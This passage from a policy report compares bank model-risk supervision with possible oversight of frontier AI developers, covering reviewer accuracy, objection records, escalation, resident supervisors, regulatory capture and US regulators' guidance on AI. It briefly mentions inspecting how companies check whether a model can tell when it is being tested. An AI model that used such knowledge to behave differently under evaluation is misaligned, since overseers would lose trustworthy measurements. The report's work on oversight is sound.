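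The study still gives reason not to rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers were each right 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. Reviewers who have read the same papers will make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The study also suggests that reviewers should report how confident they are, and that a supervisor should treat a hesitant objection or approval as weak evidence.

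AI systems cannot yet fill the gap. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs of proposals, and most of the others scored close to chance. Claude Fable 5 matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Some also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

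Two later studies of related skills had similar results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose 415 small experiments and rank them. The models produced many worthwhile ideas, but there was no clear evidence that their top choice was better than the first experiment they had written. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, and the approaches they chose fell well short of what human researchers went on to publish. None of these studies tested whether a model can find a mistake in a risk report. AI might already be useful for simpler work, such as checking whether each figure in a report matches the underlying data.

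### Tools that transfer more easily

Some parts of the bank regime do not depend on outcome data or an agreed measure of risk. The easiest of these to apply to AI developers is probably the record of what a bank changed after its reviewers objected, which SR 11-7 treated as evidence that the reviewers had influence. METR's published reviews already include some of this information, listing the issues METR raised and how many it dropped after Anthropic revised its reports. A fuller record would list each objection with its seriousness, the developer's answer, and whether the risk estimate changed. The reviewer, not the developer, would have to grade the seriousness, and the developer could publish the totals even where it had to keep the details secret.

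Giving reviewers the authority to escalate also needs no new science. At Silicon Valley Bank, auditors found faults but could not get anyone to fix them. A developer could let its safety staff and outside reviewers take an objection to the board, and require the board to answer it before release. This works only if the company's leaders are willing to delay a product. Bank examiners can lose authority as well. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

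Regulators could also copy their practice of giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolios. They would send each developer the same description of an imaginary AI system, including its test results and safeguards, and ask for a numerical estimate of the risk. If a quarter of the answers were below 1 in 2,000 and a quarter were above 1 in 50, the EBA's measure of spread would be 95%, compared with 14% for banks' VaR. This would show that the developers' judgements were far apart even if nobody knew the right answer. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, outside reviewers should estimate the same case too.

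The comparison would be less informative than it is for banks, which run the test portfolio through their real capital models. At an AI developer, people produce the estimate by writing an argument, and they could take more care over the imaginary case than over their own product. Developers would have to write down their method before they saw the case and use it for both the case and their product.

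Side-by-side inspection is closer to existing practice, since METR examined four companies in one pilot in early 2026. One team examines the same question at every company, such as how each checks whether its model can tell when it is being tested. The team does not need an ideal standard, because it can ask the weakest company why it does less than the others. The ECB had the legal power to inspect every bank it chose, but if AI inspections stay voluntary, the company with the most to hide can decline.

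The ECB's 98% floor, which delays most of the capital saving from a revised model until inspectors have examined it, is harder to copy. It works because the saving is money, which the ECB can divide and the bank can later give up. A regulator could similarly let a developer sell a new system to a limited number of customers, or for a limited range of tasks, until an inspection. But a developer that uses the system to speed up its own research cannot undo that progress if inspectors later find a fault, so the limits would have to cover internal use too. They would also have to be strict enough that a failure before the inspection was tolerable, whereas a bank with a flawed model only holds slightly too little capital for a few months.

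### The case for bank-style supervision

Wills argued that supervision combines access to information that the public cannot see with discretion over how to respond. Officials can read internal documents and interview staff. They can begin with informal advice, and can delay a release or demand changes if they find something serious. Wills thought this suited AI because officials could learn about the technology before they had to write detailed rules for it. Supervision would also show them what companies' unreleased systems can do.

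In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argued that a government should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation can meet the government's goals, supervision could meet them, and those goals matter more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills concluded that leading AI developers meet these conditions.

Some proposals draw on *resident examiners*, inspectors with permanent offices at the firm they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the OCC keeps staff at large banks, but British bank supervisors mostly do not. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the offices as a minor detail and puts more weight on having the same people watch one company all year, with frequent reports, regular meetings and occasional deep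 investigations.

The essay argues that periodic checks are not enough for such companies because firms learn to satisfy a predictable test, outsiders struggle to understand complex firms, and safety can deteriorate between inspections. The ECB's experience of inspecting models mainly when banks applied to change them supports the first reason.

Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important US banking groups. By the essay's count, three to six American companies are at the frontier of AI. Supervising them at the same rate would take 45 to 120 people. The companies could pay for this through fees, as banks do.

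### The case against

A supervisor with full access would still have no agreed method for judging the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues noted that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure an AI model's safety, but argues that this is a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules.

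That is right about the rules but too optimistic about the supervision. Flexibility helps an official who can recognise a problem. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors could see the doubtful assumption about deposits but had no specific rule against it, and they did not act for most of a year. The essay also says that supervisors usually judge a firm's process for managing risk before the risk itself. A process check would catch a developer that never tested a safeguard, much as a list of approved models would have caught Westpac, but it would miss an estimate that careful people got wrong.

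Regulatory *capture*, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee, is a greater danger under supervision than under fixed rules because supervisors have more discretion and work largely in secret. Even without corruption, officials may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or gradually adopt the views of people they admire and meet every day. Wills suggested moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining one, and running more inspections across several companies at once. But with only three to six companies, a rotating official would soon run out of new ones, and a long wait would put off the experts the supervisor needs to recruit.

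Governments may also want lenient supervision. Colliard's theory of banks' risk models predicts that a national supervisor will tolerate biased estimates when it dislikes an international standard. A government that sees AI companies as a source of national power has a similar motive, and could relax the checks without changing any law.

Approval can also mislead. JPMorgan's faulty VaR model had passed internal review, and Silicon Valley Bank held a satisfactory rating while its risk grew. An official who has accepted a developer's estimate will be embarrassed to reject it later, and customers may take fewer precautions. This objection applies more strongly to formal approval than to inspection, because a published list of faults gives less false comfort than a certificate.

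The LessWrong essay proposes reducing the security risk of outside access by having officials examine a model at the developer's offices and never take a copy away. That would protect the model, but officials' notes and reports would still be worth stealing.

### Why US bank regulators left generative AI out

The agencies that developed effective challenge have been reluctant to say how it applies to the newest AI. In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, they exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as new and fast-changing, and tell banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need.

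The OCC gave more detail in a report that May, which listed a lack of explainability, privacy and security problems, and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Validators of an ordinary credit model can study its variables and compare its forecasts with defaults. But a large language model may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may update it without the bank's involvement.

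Difficulty was probably only part of the reason. The agencies were also shortening the guidance and reducing demands on banks, and new rules for AI would have worked against that. Opinions of the result differed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* said that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to act.

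The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) promised that the agencies would request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but there was no public sign of the request by early December. In November the agencies were separately consulting on the risks banks take on from outside suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave people more time to respond.

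The OCC then filled part of the gap alone on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI after an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge a system by what could happen if it fails, not by how technically advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

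According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks. It allows the frequency and independence of a bank's checks to vary with the possible harm, how fast the system changes and how much the bank relies on a supplier. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. The framework covers how banks use AI, not how AI developers estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Those estimates are harder to validate than a chatbot or a payment agent.
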